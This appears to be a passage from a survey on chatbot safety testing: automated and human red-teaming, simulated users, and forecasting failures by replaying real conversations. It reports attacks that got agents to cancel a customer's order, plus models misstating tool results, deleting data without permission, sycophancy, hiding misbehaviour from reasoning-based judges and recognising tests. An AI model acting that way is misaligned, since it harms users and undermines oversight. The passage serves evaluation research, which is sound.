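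GPT-Red could also practise on the target before submitting an attack. When GPT-5.5 had to write one attack without practice, it did about as well as people, and much better once it could practise. Practice doesn't explain all of GPT-Red's advantage, because GPT-Red also beat GPT-5.5 when both had the same number of practice queries. Wallace and colleagues add that GPT-Red isn't better than people at everything, since people may think of kinds of attack that it doesn't consider.

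None of these comparisons gave people and programs equal budgets, and it isn't obvious what should be equal. Equal numbers of queries would favour people, who think for longer about each one, and equal hours would favour programs. Equal spending might be most useful to a developer. In *Render Before Reading* (2026), a paper on a defence for AI agents, seven experts spent 144 hours attacking the system at a cost of about $20,000, or roughly $140 an hour.

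*Render Before Reading* also combines the results of different attackers by counting a case as broken if any of them breaks it. Suppose people break 60 of 100 cases and a program breaks 50, with 30 cases broken by both. Together they break 80, so a developer who used only people would miss 20 faults. For finding faults, it matters less whether people or programs find more than whether they find different ones.

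### How adaptation changes the result

Many safety tests replay a fixed list of old attacks. Nasr and colleagues examined 12 published defences, most of which were originally reported to have attack success rates near zero. When they let the attacker adapt to each defence, the success rate rose above 90 percent for most of them. GPT-5 Mini, with no added defence, resisted every attack in one fixed set, but an automated search for attacks succeeded in 75 percent of cases, usually within a hundred queries.

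Adaptation can even make a defence look harmful. In one part of the human competition, participants attacked six model versions, each with and without a filter. For five of the six, a higher share of attempts succeeded with the filter, and the largest increase was from 9.3 to 23.8 percent. The filter is very unlikely to have made the attacks easier. It is more likely that different people made the attempts, or that participants reused what they had learned on the unfiltered version.

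Attacks also need to be developed against a strong enough model. Dziemian and colleagues took successful attacks from their competition and tried them on other models. The 44 attacks that had broken Claude Opus 4.5 worked between 44 and 81 percent of the time on each of the others. Attacks that had broken Qwen3 VL, one of the weaker models, never worked on Opus. A developer who collected attacks on a cheap, weak model and replayed them on Opus could find no failures, although people had reached 13 of the 37 goals against it.

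A simulated attacker has a similar limit when the developer also uses it for training. After OpenAI trained GPT-5.6 to resist GPT-Red's attacks, GPT-Red succeeded against it less than 4 percent of the time in the scenarios from the public competition. But GPT-5.6 still failed against 11 to nearly 50 percent of the attacks in several sets that OpenAI had kept out of training. Those sets contained attacks that had worked before, so they were harder than average. Even so, the rate below 4 percent measures resistance to an attacker that the model had trained against, and other attackers may succeed more often.

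GPT-5.6 also resisted all the human attacks saved from the competition, apart from one that the judge had scored wrongly. This test was another replay, using attacks that people had written against older models. Those people might find new attacks if they could practise on GPT-5.6.

An attack developed in simulation can still work in reality. OpenAI's office has a vending machine run by an AI agent, and GPT-Red practised on a simulated copy of that agent before attacking the real one. It achieved all three of its goals, which included lowering a price and cancelling another customer's order. In this one case, the simulation didn't need to be perfect for the attack to carry over.

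### Claims of safety from attack tests

A successful attack shows that a fault exists, but not how often real attackers will succeed. In the public competition, participants could see the whole conversation and knew exactly which action the agent had to take. Real attackers would often have to guess both, so Dziemian and colleagues warn against treating the success rates as forecasts. The success rate per attempt also depends on who took part, and a few skilled participants had a large effect on the results.

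Ranking models by safety requires the same goals, comparable attackers and budgets, and a judge that makes similar errors on each model. The competition met these conditions fairly well. It hid the models' names, and most models faced between 130 and 160 attackers. The ranking also changed little as attempts accumulated. It is reasonable evidence that Claude Opus 4.5 was harder to attack in this way than Gemini 2.5 Pro.

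A claim that a system is safe needs more, since a search may fail only because the attacker was weak or the goal was impossible. *SAFESEARCH* (Dong, Guo and colleagues, 2026) deals with impossible goals by first checking that each test can make a baseline system fail. The competition offers a similar check. Nobody reached 24 of the goals against Opus, but people reached all of them against Gemini, so the goals were possible and the participants were capable. This supports the limited claim that Opus resisted a few hundred attempts per goal, on average, by a mixed group of people with good information about the target.

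OpenAI reports that CAISI, a government institute it works with, found weaknesses in one of OpenAI's agents but at first thought attackers couldn't use them. After further work, CAISI's specialists combined the weaknesses into an attack that succeeded about half the time. If they had stopped earlier, the test would have overstated the agent's safety.

The claim also becomes outdated as attackers learn and the product changes. Dziemian and colleagues therefore planned to repeat the competition with new scenarios and models, and *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) lists six rounds between late 2025 and August 2026. A developer can use results from an old round to check that known faults haven't returned, but to support a claim that the current product is safe, the developer needs new attempts by people and programs that can adapt to it.

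## Attempts to make simulated users behave like people

Researchers have adapted methods used to narrow the reality gap in robotics to simulated users. They vary the personas, fit them to recordings of real people, or train a model on real conversations. Most check whether the simulated users write and behave more like people. They rarely check whether the chatbot succeeds or fails as often with simulated users as with real people, which matters more for a safety test.

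### Many personas, one model

Giving simulated users varied personas is the counterpart of domain randomisation in robotics, but it changes only the model's instructions. The same model still plays every user, so the personas don't vary any habits it brings to all of them.

A more detailed persona can even make a simulated user less realistic. In *Synthetic Users, Real Differences*, Liu, Yun and colleagues (2026) collected about 1,000 real conversations with chatbots on 16 subjects, from cybersecurity to mental health. They summarised the task in each conversation and had simulated users attempt it. Their framework, realsim, compares the real and simulated conversations on eight dimensions: what users ask for, the feedback they give, their emotions, the personal details they reveal, their knowledge, message length, vocabulary and errors.

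Some simulated users had the generic persona "a human user". Others had a persona that a language model wrote for the task, such as "a newly diagnosed adult with type 2 diabetes". In the table, a distance of 0 for personal details means that simulated users reveal the same mix of details as people do.

| Who plays the user | Persona | Words per conversation | Distance for personal details |
|---|---|---|---|
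| People | – | 150 | 0 |
| GPT-4o-mini | Generic | 418 | 49.6 |
| GPT-4o-mini | Task-specific | 524 | 77.7 |
| GPT-5.2 | Generic | 659 | 58.0 |
| GPT-5.2 | Task-specific | 2,102 | 91.5 |
| Gemma 3 | Generic | 309 | 57.9 |
| Gemma 3 | Task-specific | 412 | 89.0 |

When a simulated user's prompt includes a diagnosis, the model tends to mention it even in a question about diet, where a real person may never bring it up. A detailed persona in a crisis test could likewise give the chatbot clues that a real person would leave out.

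Another problem is that models exaggerate instructions about emotion to different degrees. *RealUserSim* (Zhu, Tan and colleagues, 2026) examined τ-bench tasks that tell the simulated customer to be "extremely distraught". Llama 3 70B added stage directions about sobbing and choking back tears, while GPT-4o wrote only that it was upset. GPT-5-mini's messages averaged 1,218 characters with such instructions and 514 without them. The same persona can therefore make a test harder or easier depending on which model plays it.

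A developer could also vary the model. *Measuring and Mitigating the Distributional Gap Between Real and Simulated User Behaviors* (Mehri, Laban and colleagues, 2026) compared 24 simulated users with real ones on coding and writing tasks, using 5,000 real conversations for each kind of task. A language model described how the user behaved in each conversation, and the researchers sorted the descriptions into 500 groups. They then measured how differently the real and simulated conversations were spread across the groups, with 0 meaning no difference.

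Two sets of real users differed from each other by 0.028 on coding and 0.020 on writing. Gemini 3.1 Pro, the general-purpose model closest to real users, differed from them by 0.246 and 0.466. Many of the 24 models were also very similar to one another, especially those from the same family.

Mixing two models helped a little when they behaved differently. Drawing each user at random from Gemini 3.1 Pro or GPT-5.4 reduced the gap on coding from 0.246 to 0.226. Adding Claude Haiku 4.5 to a Gemma model that behaved much like it increased the gap from 0.297 to 0.346. Similarly, extra training partners for game-playing agents helped mainly when they added new behaviour.

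*Is Synthetic Data Good Enough to Train User Simulators?*, by Wu and Khatua, suggests why mixing models has limited value. They measured how predictable replies to Reddit posts were to the model Qwen3-8B. GPT-4o-mini's replies were about as predictable to Qwen3-8B as its own, even though different companies built the two models. Human replies were less predictable and much more varied. For example, many people mocked the poster, whereas the models mostly agreed or disagreed for similar reasons. If different models share a narrow range of replies, a developer can combine several of them and still miss much of what people do.

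### Telling the model how people behave

Zhou and colleagues, who had compared 31 simulated customers with people, turned their findings into instructions for GPT-5-mini. They told it to reveal information gradually, vary its tone, express uncertainty, ask for clarification, push back, and show frustration after errors. The model then played the customer in 50 τ-bench tasks, half from the shop and half from the airline.

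| | People | Usual prompt | New prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Polite messages | 11% | 44% | 28% |
| Share of words in the first two messages | 32% | 43% | 38% |
| Messages expressing uncertainty | 6% | 7% | 13% |
| Messages containing a long dash | 1.7% | 59% | 73% |
| Messages expressing emotion | 1.3% | 1.3% | 0.7% |
| Messages changing approach | 12% | 8% | 6% |
| Similarity to people, out of 100 | – | 70.9 | 64.6 |
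| Calibration error | – | 0.18 | 0.29 |

The new prompt made the simulated customer less polite and slower to give out information, as people are. It also made the customer twice as uncertain as people, and emotional messages became rarer even though the prompt included an instruction to show frustration. Overall, the simulated customer became less similar to people, and the chatbot's success rates moved further from its success rates with people.

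Chance could explain part of the rise in calibration error. Two groups of people differed by about 0.08 across all 165 tasks, and with only 50 tasks the same randomness would produce a difference of roughly 0.15, close to the usual prompt's 0.18. Zhou and colleagues call this a small initial experiment and don't conclude that prompting can never work. But the experiment shows that a developer can correct several of a simulated user's habits at once and still get a less accurate test.

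### Profiles drawn from real users

*RealUserSim* matches simulated users to particular people, much as an engineer measures a robot's joints to match a simulator to one particular machine. Zhu and colleagues took conversations from WildChat, a public collection of chats with ChatGPT models, and had GPT-4o write profiles of 7,275 users. Each profile contains up to 15 instructions, such as to write "hmm" when hesitating, with examples of each from the person's messages. It also includes whatever GPT-4o could learn or infer about the person's age, education and work.

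To test the profiles, the researchers chose 600 real conversations and had GPT-4o play each user twice, once with only the task and once with both the task and the profile. GPT-4o also judged whether the simulated user matched the original on five dimensions. With the profile, the average match rate rose from 24.2 to 45.3 percent. The rate for technical knowledge was about 93 percent in both cases. The average for the other four dimensions (personality, writing style, how users share information, and how they pace the conversation) rose from about 7 to 33 percent.

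This was an easier test than predicting how an unfamiliar person would behave. Zhu and colleagues removed any examples that came from the conversation they were testing, but they kept the instructions, which GPT-4o had often based partly on that same conversation. Only 70 of the 600 profiles came entirely from other conversations.

The team also gave randomly chosen profiles to simulated customers in τ-bench, with GPT-4.1 as the chatbot. Across six models playing the customer, average success fell by 3.2 points on airline tasks and 3.5 on retail tasks. Some of the new failures look realistic, such as when a customer who wrote "GIMME A REFUND PLS" led the chatbot to treat a request for compensation as a cancellation. Another failure was the simulated customer's fault, because it was supposed to insist on a refund five times but agreed to cancel at the first offer.

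The lower success rates don't show that the test became more accurate, since nobody tested the same chatbot with people. The profiles may not have caused the drop either. With gpt-oss-20b as the customer, success rose by 7.3 points on airline tasks and fell by 15.5 on retail tasks. According to Zhu and colleagues, that model ignores the part of the prompt that contains the profile. If so, these changes, which are much larger than the average, came from something else, such as chance.

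### Shoppers with a good and a bad chatbot

Profiles describe how a person wrote to one chatbot, but a developer needs to know how people would react to the next version. In *ConvApparel*, Google researchers Meshi, Balog and colleagues (2026) tested this by paying 897 people to look for clothes with a chatbot, as if shopping for themselves. They randomly assigned about a fifth of the tasks to a deliberately bad chatbot, which misread keywords and dwelt on trivia. After each task, participants reread the conversation and rated how they had felt at each turn. The collection contains 4,146 conversations.

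The team built three simulated shoppers from Gemini models. They gave the first only written instructions, gave the second the instructions plus three similar human conversations before each message, and fine-tuned the third on the human conversations. The two that used human conversations behaved more like people on most measures, including message length and how often they accepted a recommendation.

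Even so, a program the team had trained to detect simulated shoppers was 99 percent accurate, and gave the simulated conversations an average 0.4 percent chance of being human. A much simpler program that used only single words and word pairs was 92 percent accurate. Such clues don't necessarily affect a test's result, as *ImpactBench* found when it changed simulated users' typing style.

In the most demanding test, the researchers built two of the simulated shoppers using only human conversations with the good chatbot, then had them talk to the bad one. Both became more frustrated, asked for clarification more often and accepted fewer recommendations, as people had. Meshi and Goldman (2026) report in *ConvApparel*, Google's announcement of the work, that the shopper given only written instructions stayed unnaturally polite and patient.

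This is the best evidence here that simulated users can learn how people react to an unfamiliar chatbot, although it covers only one kind of bad chatbot in one kind of shop. Also, a language model rated frustration from the text, and its ratings had a rank correlation of only 0.17 with people's own reports. Human observers' ratings did no better, with a correlation of 0.12 with those reports, but had a much higher correlation of 0.49 with the model's ratings. A judge and a clinician could likewise agree about a transcript while both misread how the person felt.

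Meshi and Goldman do not establish how realistic simulated users need to be before a chatbot trained with them works well with people. Finding out would require training chatbots with different simulated shoppers and then testing each chatbot with real customers.

### Models trained to be users

Most simulated users are assistant models playing the part of a user. UserLM and HumanLM are small models that researchers trained to write as users, in UserLM's case on people's messages in WildChat. *Disclosure-Gated User Simulation for Companion-Agent Evaluation* (Liu, He and colleagues, 2026) cites a finding by UserLM's developers that changing the simulated user moved the same strong assistant's score by 17.2 points. That figure doesn't show which score is closer to the one the assistant would get with people.

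HumanLM's developers claim in the title of their 2026 paper that "state alignment beats response imitation". They train the model to match what is going on in a user's mind as well as the user's words. Wu and Khatua, who worked on it, say they first spent a month trying to train on replies written by language models. The training score climbed steadily with 10,000 of those replies but barely moved with about 10,000 human ones, so a team that looked only at the artificial data could have concluded that the training worked.

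UserLM and HumanLM did poorly in Zhou and colleagues' comparison and much better in Mehri and colleagues'. On τ-bench, UserLM had a calibration error of 0.140 and HumanLM 0.192, compared with 0.096 for GPT-4o. The last column of the table gives the best result by any general-purpose model on each measure.

| | UserLM | HumanLM | Best general-purpose model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Similarity to people in τ-bench, out of 100 | 62.0 | 46.9 | 76.0 |
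| Gap from real users, coding | 0.349 | 0.247 | 0.246 |
| Gap from real users, writing | 0.411 | 0.531 | 0.466 |

UserLM was also the closest to people overall in Liu, Yun and colleagues' comparison, although its vocabulary was far narrower than people's. Both good results for UserLM are somewhat weaker evidence because the comparisons used conversations from WildChat, which UserLM had trained on.

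The kind of task probably explains much of the remaining difference. In the WildChat comparisons, the simulated user has a loose goal, such as writing a CV, and can pursue it in any way that people do. A τ-bench customer must remember order numbers, follow conditions and keep to a script, which UserLM often failed to do. In a crisis test, the simulated user has to both sound like a person in distress and keep track of a hidden history for up to 30 turns. Meshi and colleagues call for research on this balance between realism and control.

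### Making disclosure depend on the chatbot

Simulated users often reveal too much too soon, and some researchers have tried to fix this with an explicit rule. The user in *CompanionBench* (2026), a test of companion chatbots, has a hidden level of trust that rises when the chatbot shows empathy and falls when it judges or lectures. Liu, He and colleagues stated the full rule and tested it.

Each persona comes with a list of things the user might say, sorted by depth. The level of trust $\ell$ runs from 0 to 4 and sets the deepest material the user may reveal:

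$$\text{deepest material allowed}=\begin{cases}\text{facts} & \ell<2\\ \text{feelings} & 2\le\ell<4\\ \text{deep vulnerability} & \ell=4\end{cases}$$

Suppose a user mentions trouble sleeping. If the chatbot accurately names the feeling behind it, trust rises to level 2 and the user may admit to being lonely. If the chatbot keeps this up for at least two exchanges, trust reaches level 3. Level 4 requires it to respond well to a feeling the user has shared, without avoiding the subject or lecturing. A lecture lowers trust by one level and makes the user guarded about the subject. A bland reply lowers trust to level 1 from any higher level, so at level 4 it lowers trust more than a lecture does. The designers chose this difference and didn't measure it in people.

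The researchers trained language models to follow the rule and tested each persona with a supportive chatbot and a provoking one. They scored a persona +1 if it went beyond facts only with the supportive chatbot, −1 if it did so only with the provoking one, and 0 otherwise. An untrained model averaged 0.14 in English, so its disclosure hardly depended on how the chatbot behaved. A trained model averaged 0.68.

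The improvement came almost entirely from conversations that the team generated to illustrate the rule. In Chinese, a model trained only on those conversations scored 0.61, compared with 0.08 for one trained only on real conversations. The real conversations were poor training data, partly because raters judged the chatbot's behaviour good in only 2.28 percent of them. The trained model therefore learned a theory of how people open up, which may or may not be right.

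The evidence for this rule is mixed. In 999 real conversations, people tended to share deeper material after the chatbot had met the rule's conditions, but the rule didn't reliably predict how much they eventually revealed. An apparent link shrank from 0.49 to 0.15, with a confidence interval that included zero, when separate judge calls rated the person and the chatbot. Liu, He and colleagues add that people may open up to a machine more readily than the rule allows.

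Five raters, all members of the research team, also compared a real person's next message with one written by a trained model. They mistook the model's message for the real one in 37.8 percent of 360 judgements, compared with the 50 percent expected if they couldn't tell the difference.

One version of the simulated user ranked 12 chatbots almost exactly as the published *CompanionBench* results had, with a correlation of 0.993. But the published results came from an earlier simulated user built on the same rule, so the correlation shows that two simulations agree, not whether the chatbots would rank the same way with people. When GPT-5.1 was prompted to play the user, the ranking again changed little, but every chatbot scored higher.

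### Simulating psychological causes

*SimAI* (Li, Narang and colleagues, 2026) tries to model why a vulnerable person behaves as they do. Its networks, built from 516 published psychotherapy cases, link events, thoughts, emotions, behaviour and physical sensations. A link can run one way, as from fear to difficulty concentrating, or both ways, as when anxiety leads to isolation, which makes the anxiety worse. Some links start out hidden because patients may not recognise or report them, but the conversation can reveal them.

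One model, the Observer, builds the network from a patient's profile, and another, the Actor, plays the patient. During training, the Observer tries to reconstruct the network from the Actor's conversations, and the Actor earns a higher score when the reconstruction is closer to the original. This rewards the Actor for behaving consistently with its network, but if the Observer represents depression incorrectly, the Actor will learn to reproduce the errors.

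Thirty mental-health professionals and trainees tested SimAI against three other simulated patients. Each participant wrote a profile for a condition they said they knew well, then interviewed all four patients for 15 minutes apiece without knowing which was which. SimAI had the highest average ratings for authenticity (4.60 out of 5) and resemblance to real patients (4.47). It scored 3.87 for staying in role, below the 4.47 scored by the best of the other three.

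These ratings show that people with clinical knowledge find SimAI's patients realistic. The study had no real patients to compare them with. Li, Narang and colleagues say the ratings don't show that the networks match what drives real patients' behaviour.

The team also used SimAI to test three chatbots in long conversations with 42 simulated users at risk of delusions. GPT-4o gave the riskiest replies and Claude Opus 4.5 the safest, with Gemini 3 Pro in between. The failures resembled those that experts had found by acting as vulnerable users, so they are worth investigating. The researchers didn't test whether the chatbots fail as often, or rank in the same order, with real users.

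### Why people are harder to measure than friction

An engineer can measure a floor's friction by dragging a block across it, and the result still holds when a different robot walks there. There is no equivalent measurement for people, because their behavior depends on the chatbot. Someone who would tell a warm chatbot about suicidal thoughts may tell a curt one nothing, so a recording of one conversation doesn't reliably predict the other. Of these studies, only Google's built simulated users from people's conversations with one chatbot and then compared them with people using a different chatbot.

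The data also lack the conversations that safety tests need most. Liu, He and colleagues discarded every record of an acute crisis. *RealUserSim* and realsim both started from a version of WildChat that excludes toxic conversations, and some of the most relevant ones may have been removed with them. OpenAI estimated that 0.15 percent of ChatGPT's weekly users show explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. At that rate, about 11 of the 7,275 people behind *RealUserSim*'s profiles would have shown such signs. Companies and clinics hold more such conversations but have good reason to keep them private.

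Even with more data, a general measure of similarity could miss a rare group. One of Mehri and colleagues' measures compares the share of real users in each group, $P(c)$, with the share of simulated users, $Q(c)$:

$$\text{KL}(P\,\|\,Q)=\sum_c P(c)\,\ln\frac{P(c)}{Q(c)}$$

Suppose 1 percent of real users and 0.1 percent of simulated users hide a crisis, and the two populations are otherwise identical. The measure is then about 0.014, which is smaller than the 0.016 to 0.025 that Mehri and colleagues found between two sets of real users. But if the chatbot fails only with people who hide a crisis, the test will show failures at a tenth of the real rate.

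None of these studies shows that a repaired simulator can predict safety outcomes for people whose conversations were not used to build or adjust it. To show that, researchers would need to fit simulated users to one group of people, predict how often a new chatbot will fail with a second group, and then check the prediction by having the second group use the chatbot. They could do this now with chatbots that handle refunds or minor ailments, where a failure does little harm.

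## Safety tests compared with records of real use

A company can predict how often its chatbot will fail, then check the prediction by releasing the chatbot and counting the failures. Records of real use cover people who actually have the problem they describe, some of whom write hundreds of messages or come back every night. The records also cover uses that no test designer thought of.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

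OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes a GPT-4o update that did well in testing but went wrong once the public used it. OpenAI released the update to ChatGPT users on 24 and 25 April. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. The new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. The problem was clear by Sunday 27 April, and OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions that night. On Monday it began restoring the old version, a process that took about 24 hours.

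OpenAI's tests without users had generally looked good, but none of those it used to decide on a release measured sycophancy. A small group of real users had tried the update and seemed to like it. Some expert testers said its behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it because of the positive signals from users, and later called this the wrong decision.

The trial overstated safety even though its users were real, because it measured whether people liked the replies, and people often like flattery. Replacing simulated users with real ones wouldn't fix a test with this flaw. The trial also counted the same kind of thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings that OpenAI had partly used to train the new version. A robot policy has a similar problem when it is tested in the simulator it was trained in.

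### Long conversations

Four months later, OpenAI acknowledged in *Helping people when they need it most* (2025) that ChatGPT's safeguards can become less reliable as a conversation gets longer. ChatGPT might correctly suggest a suicide hotline when someone first mentions wanting to die, then, many messages later, give an answer that breaks its safety rules. OpenAI didn't say how long a conversation runs before this starts or how often it happens.

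Longer conversations would contain more failures even if the safeguards never weakened. If each reply has an independent 0.1 percent chance of being unsafe, the chance of at least one unsafe reply is about 3 percent in a conversation with 30 replies and 26 percent in one with 300. VERA-MH stops after 30 turns and SAFE-Teen after 20 exchanges, so both can overstate safety for the heaviest users, even with lifelike simulated users.

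By October 2025, OpenAI had built a test from long conversations likely to cause failures, and estimated that its latest models stayed over 95 percent reliable. Danger can also build up across separate chats. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) announced changes to help ChatGPT notice risk that emerges over time. OpenAI ran some tests of GPT-6 Astra with a safeguard that combines warning signs from several conversations. A test can't check this kind of safeguard if its simulated users have no earlier conversations.

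### Test scores and real traffic

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) reports how an update to GPT-5 affected unwanted replies in tests and in real use. Each test contained more than 1,000 difficult conversations.

| Subject | Unwanted replies in the test, before and after | Reduction in the test | Estimated reduction in real use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis, mania and similar problems | 73% to 8% | 89% | 65% |
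| Self-harm and suicide | 23% to 9% | 61% | 65% |
| Emotional reliance on the chatbot | 50% to 3% | 94% | about 80% |

The model improved in all three areas, as the tests indicated, but the tests overstated two of the improvements. For psychosis and mania, 11 percent of the earlier failures remained in the test, compared with an estimated 35 percent in real use. The reductions for self-harm were close in the test and in real use, but the real-use estimate also includes the effect of other new safeguards. OpenAI published both sets of figures after the update, so the test results were not forecasts.

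OpenAI's choice of test conversations may explain some of the exaggeration. It built its tests for mental health and emotional reliance around cases that its existing models handled badly. Suppose two models each fail in one conversation in a thousand, but never in the same one. On a test made entirely of the old model's failures, the old model would score 0 percent and the new one 100 percent, even though they are equally safe.

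### What the records miss

The relevant conversations are hard to find because they are rare. OpenAI estimates that 0.01 percent of messages show possible signs of psychosis or mania. Suppose a classifier catches 99 percent of those messages and wrongly flags 0.1 percent of the rest. In a million messages, it would correctly flag 99 and wrongly flag about 1,000. OpenAI accepts some false alarms because a stricter classifier would miss more real cases.

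Missed cases are harder to correct because nobody reviews them. OpenAI found that ChatGPT sometimes failed to block harmful content because a classifier underestimated its severity. If a company uses the same classifier to block replies and to count failures, its worst misses won't appear in the count. People also disagree about what counts as a failure. The clinicians who rated ChatGPT's replies on these subjects agreed with one another 71 to 77 percent of the time.

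A chat log ends when the person closes the chat, so it usually can't show whether they then called a hotline or took an overdose. The company may never hear about any harm unless a relative or doctor connects it to the chatbot. In the Oxford trial, by contrast, researchers asked every participant what they would do next.

Companies also decide what to measure and what to publish, and outsiders usually can't check the results because the conversations are private. Anthropic has given some outside researchers indirect access to conversations with Claude. The researchers propose questions and try out the analysis on the public WildChat conversations, but they depend on Anthropic to run it on the Claude conversations. Anthropic helps with the technical set-up and checks for legal risk, but says it doesn't steer the research towards flattering findings.

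### Replaying real conversations

In its system card for GPT-5.6, OpenAI estimated failure rates by having the new model rewrite the final reply in real conversations. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, by Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, explains this method and compares its forecasts with what happened after release.

Each test uses a recent ChatGPT conversation, with identifying details removed, cut off after a randomly chosen user message. The new model writes the next reply, and a judge model checks it for 20 kinds of misbehaviour. After the release, the same judge checks replies from real use. People wrote all the user messages, so the test involves no simulated user.

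OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) examined about 1.3 million conversations from four releases between August 2025 and March 2026. It reports that the median forecast was wrong by a factor of 1.5. If the true rate is 10 in 100,000, an error of that size means a forecast of 15 or about 6.7 in 100,000.

Replays also predicted the direction of change better than OpenAI's tests built from difficult prompts. The team compared the two methods on nine kinds of disallowed content, such as hate and self-harm, across three new releases. In 13 cases, the real rate rose or fell by a factor of at least 1.5. Replays predicted the direction in 12 of those cases, and the difficult prompts did so in 7.

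The simple assumption that the new model would fail as often as the old one was harder to beat. For GPT-5.4, replays gave closer estimates for 11 of the 20 kinds of misbehaviour, but were no better overall on the team's main measure. They did better where rates had changed by a factor of at least 1.5, giving the closer estimate in 8 of 11 cases. Developers most need a warning about these larger changes, which the assumption of no change cannot provide.

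### The forecasts for GPT-5.4

The table shows some of the forecasts, in unwanted replies per 100,000.

| Kind of reply | Previous model in real use | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4 in real use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misstating or inventing tool results | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Help with violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Unsafe help with self-harm | 5.1 | 5.5 | 3.7 |
| Reinforcing delusions or mania | 3.5 | 3.1 | 5.2 |
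| Encouraging emotional reliance | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 |
| "Calculator hacking" | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The method correctly predicted that false statements about tools would triple. It also predicted that the new model would encourage emotional reliance slightly less often than the previous model had, but the real rate was three times the forecast. That forecast was based on about 21 such replies in roughly 200,000 conversations, so chance is very unlikely to explain the error. The forecast for delusions and mania was based on only about six replies, so chance could explain its error.

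The forecast was too low for eight of the 11 kinds of disallowed or sensitive content, too high for two and correct for one, so the signed gap, as defined for simulated users, was usually positive. Forecast and real rates across three releases had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale, but correlation doesn't measure whether forecasts tend to be too low.

In calculator hacking, the model uses its web browser to do arithmetic while acting as if it had searched for information. This behavior first appeared in GPT-5.1, and Williams and colleagues found that an automated check of replayed conversations would have revealed it before release. But their forecast of how often GPT-5.4 would do it was 21 times too low. They attribute most of their largest errors to differences between the replay system and the live product, and have since fixed one likely cause.

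OpenAI registered a set of forecasts on 6 March 2026, before GPT-5.4 came out, but they didn't beat either the difficult prompts or the assumption of no change by a statistically significant margin. OpenAI replaced them on 20 April, after the release but before anyone on the team had seen the results, and the figures in the table come from this later set. After seeing the results, the team also corrected errors in the rates it was comparing its forecasts with, and these corrections made the method look less impressive. The paper discloses each of these changes.

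A perfect match between the forecast and measured failure rates wouldn't prove that either was correct, because the same judge graded both. If the judge missed half the failures each time, the two rates would agree, but the true rate would be twice as high.

For a typical kind of misbehaviour, the rate in real use varied more from week to week within one release than from one release to the next, although OpenAI was also updating the model's instructions during those weeks.

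The sample left out people who had not allowed OpenAI to use their data to improve models, as well as temporary chats, which some people may prefer for their most private problems. OpenAI says the method also cannot detect failures rarer than about one in 200,000 messages.

Researchers outside OpenAI can instead replay public conversations, such as those in WildChat. With WildChat, the average error was a factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for recent ChatGPT conversations, and the method identified the better of two models 63.9 percent of the time. The WildChat conversations date from 2023 and 2024. They were also held with ChatGPT models, so replaying them may give less accurate predictions for other companies' chatbots.

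### The user's next message

A replay can't show how the user would have answered the new reply. Suppose a user writes that they can't sleep, the old model suggests drinking less coffee, and the user thanks it and leaves. The new model asks whether something is troubling them. The user might have described a crisis or closed the chat, but the record contains only their answer to the advice about coffee.

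This affects the failure rate because each model helps to create the conversations it later has to deal with. Let $x$ be a conversation up to the user's latest message, and $f_{\text{new}}(x)$ the chance that the new model's next reply is unsafe. A replay estimates

$$F_{\text{replay}}=\sum_x p_{\text{old}}(x)\,f_{\text{new}}(x)$$

while the rate after release is

$$F_{\text{real}}=\sum_x p_{\text{new}}(x)\,f_{\text{new}}(x)$$

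where $p_{\text{old}}$ and $p_{\text{new}}$ are how often each conversation arises with the old and new models. Suppose the new model encourages dependence in 10 percent of its replies to people who are already attached to it, and never otherwise. If such people send 1 percent of messages to the old model, the replay gives a failure rate of 0.1 percent. If the new model is warmer and their share rises to 3 percent, the real rate is 0.3 percent. The learned corrections in robotics have the same weakness when the policy changes.

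This may partly explain why the forecast for emotional reliance was too low. It can't be the whole explanation, because when the team replayed conversations from GPT-5.4's own release, no estimate changed by more than a factor of about 2.5.

A developer needs a simulated user to continue a conversation past one reply, and this reintroduces the original reality gap. Williams and colleagues simulated several turns in early experiments and found no meaningful improvement.

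A limited release can show how people respond without exposing everyone to the new model. OpenAI did this with an internal model designed to work alone for very long periods. Staff saw unwanted behaviour that the company's tests had missed, so OpenAI paused access, built new tests from those incidents, and restored access with stronger safeguards. OpenAI had also limited its GPT-4o trial to a small group, but it did not measure sycophancy during that trial.

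### Replaying an agent's work

Replays are harder when a model acts as an agent, because it may read files, run programs and change databases hundreds of times before it finishes. Letting an unreleased model do this on live systems could cause the harm the test is meant to predict. Williams and colleagues therefore have another language model simulate the tools' responses. They improved the simulation by giving this second model the original responses, a copy of the code as it was at the time, examples of past responses, and read-only access to online services. A judge model then compared real and simulated versions of the same work and had to pick the real one. It mistook the simulated version for the real one 49.5 percent of the time, up from 11.6 percent without these additions.

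OpenAI used this method to compare GPT-6 Astra with GPT-5.6 Sol on 54,218 past coding tasks from its own staff. The judge found serious misbehaviour, such as deleting stored data without permission, in 34 of Astra's runs and 73 of Sol's. However, the judge relied on the models' written reasoning, and OpenAI reports that Astra's reasoning reveals less about its misbehaviour than earlier models' did. Part of the drop could therefore come from cases the judge missed.

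Astra's reasoning also showed signs that the model recognized it was being tested in 9.6 percent of the replayed tasks, compared with 2.8 percent for Sol and 0.76 percent in the original work. When OpenAI left out every task where either model showed such signs, Astra still had about 57 percent fewer serious flags than Sol.

### How often models recognise tests

Williams and colleagues measured in three ways whether GPT-5.2 recognized tests. They gave a separate copy of the model a finished transcript and asked whether it came from a test. This method comes from Needham and colleagues' 2025 paper *Large language models often know when they are being evaluated*. They also searched the model's reasoning for statements that it was in an alignment test, and for any discussion of how someone might grade or monitor it. The table includes tests for scheming, which means secretly working against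 the developer or user, and for cheating on tasks.

| Sign of test recognition | Real use | Replays | Scheming tests | Cheating tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate copy classifies it as a test | 5.38% | 5.12% | 99.99% | 100% |
| Reasoning mentions an alignment test | 0.018% | 0.007% | 26.8% | 1.2% |
| Reasoning about grading or monitoring | 0.12% | 0.076% | 61.9% | 76.0% |

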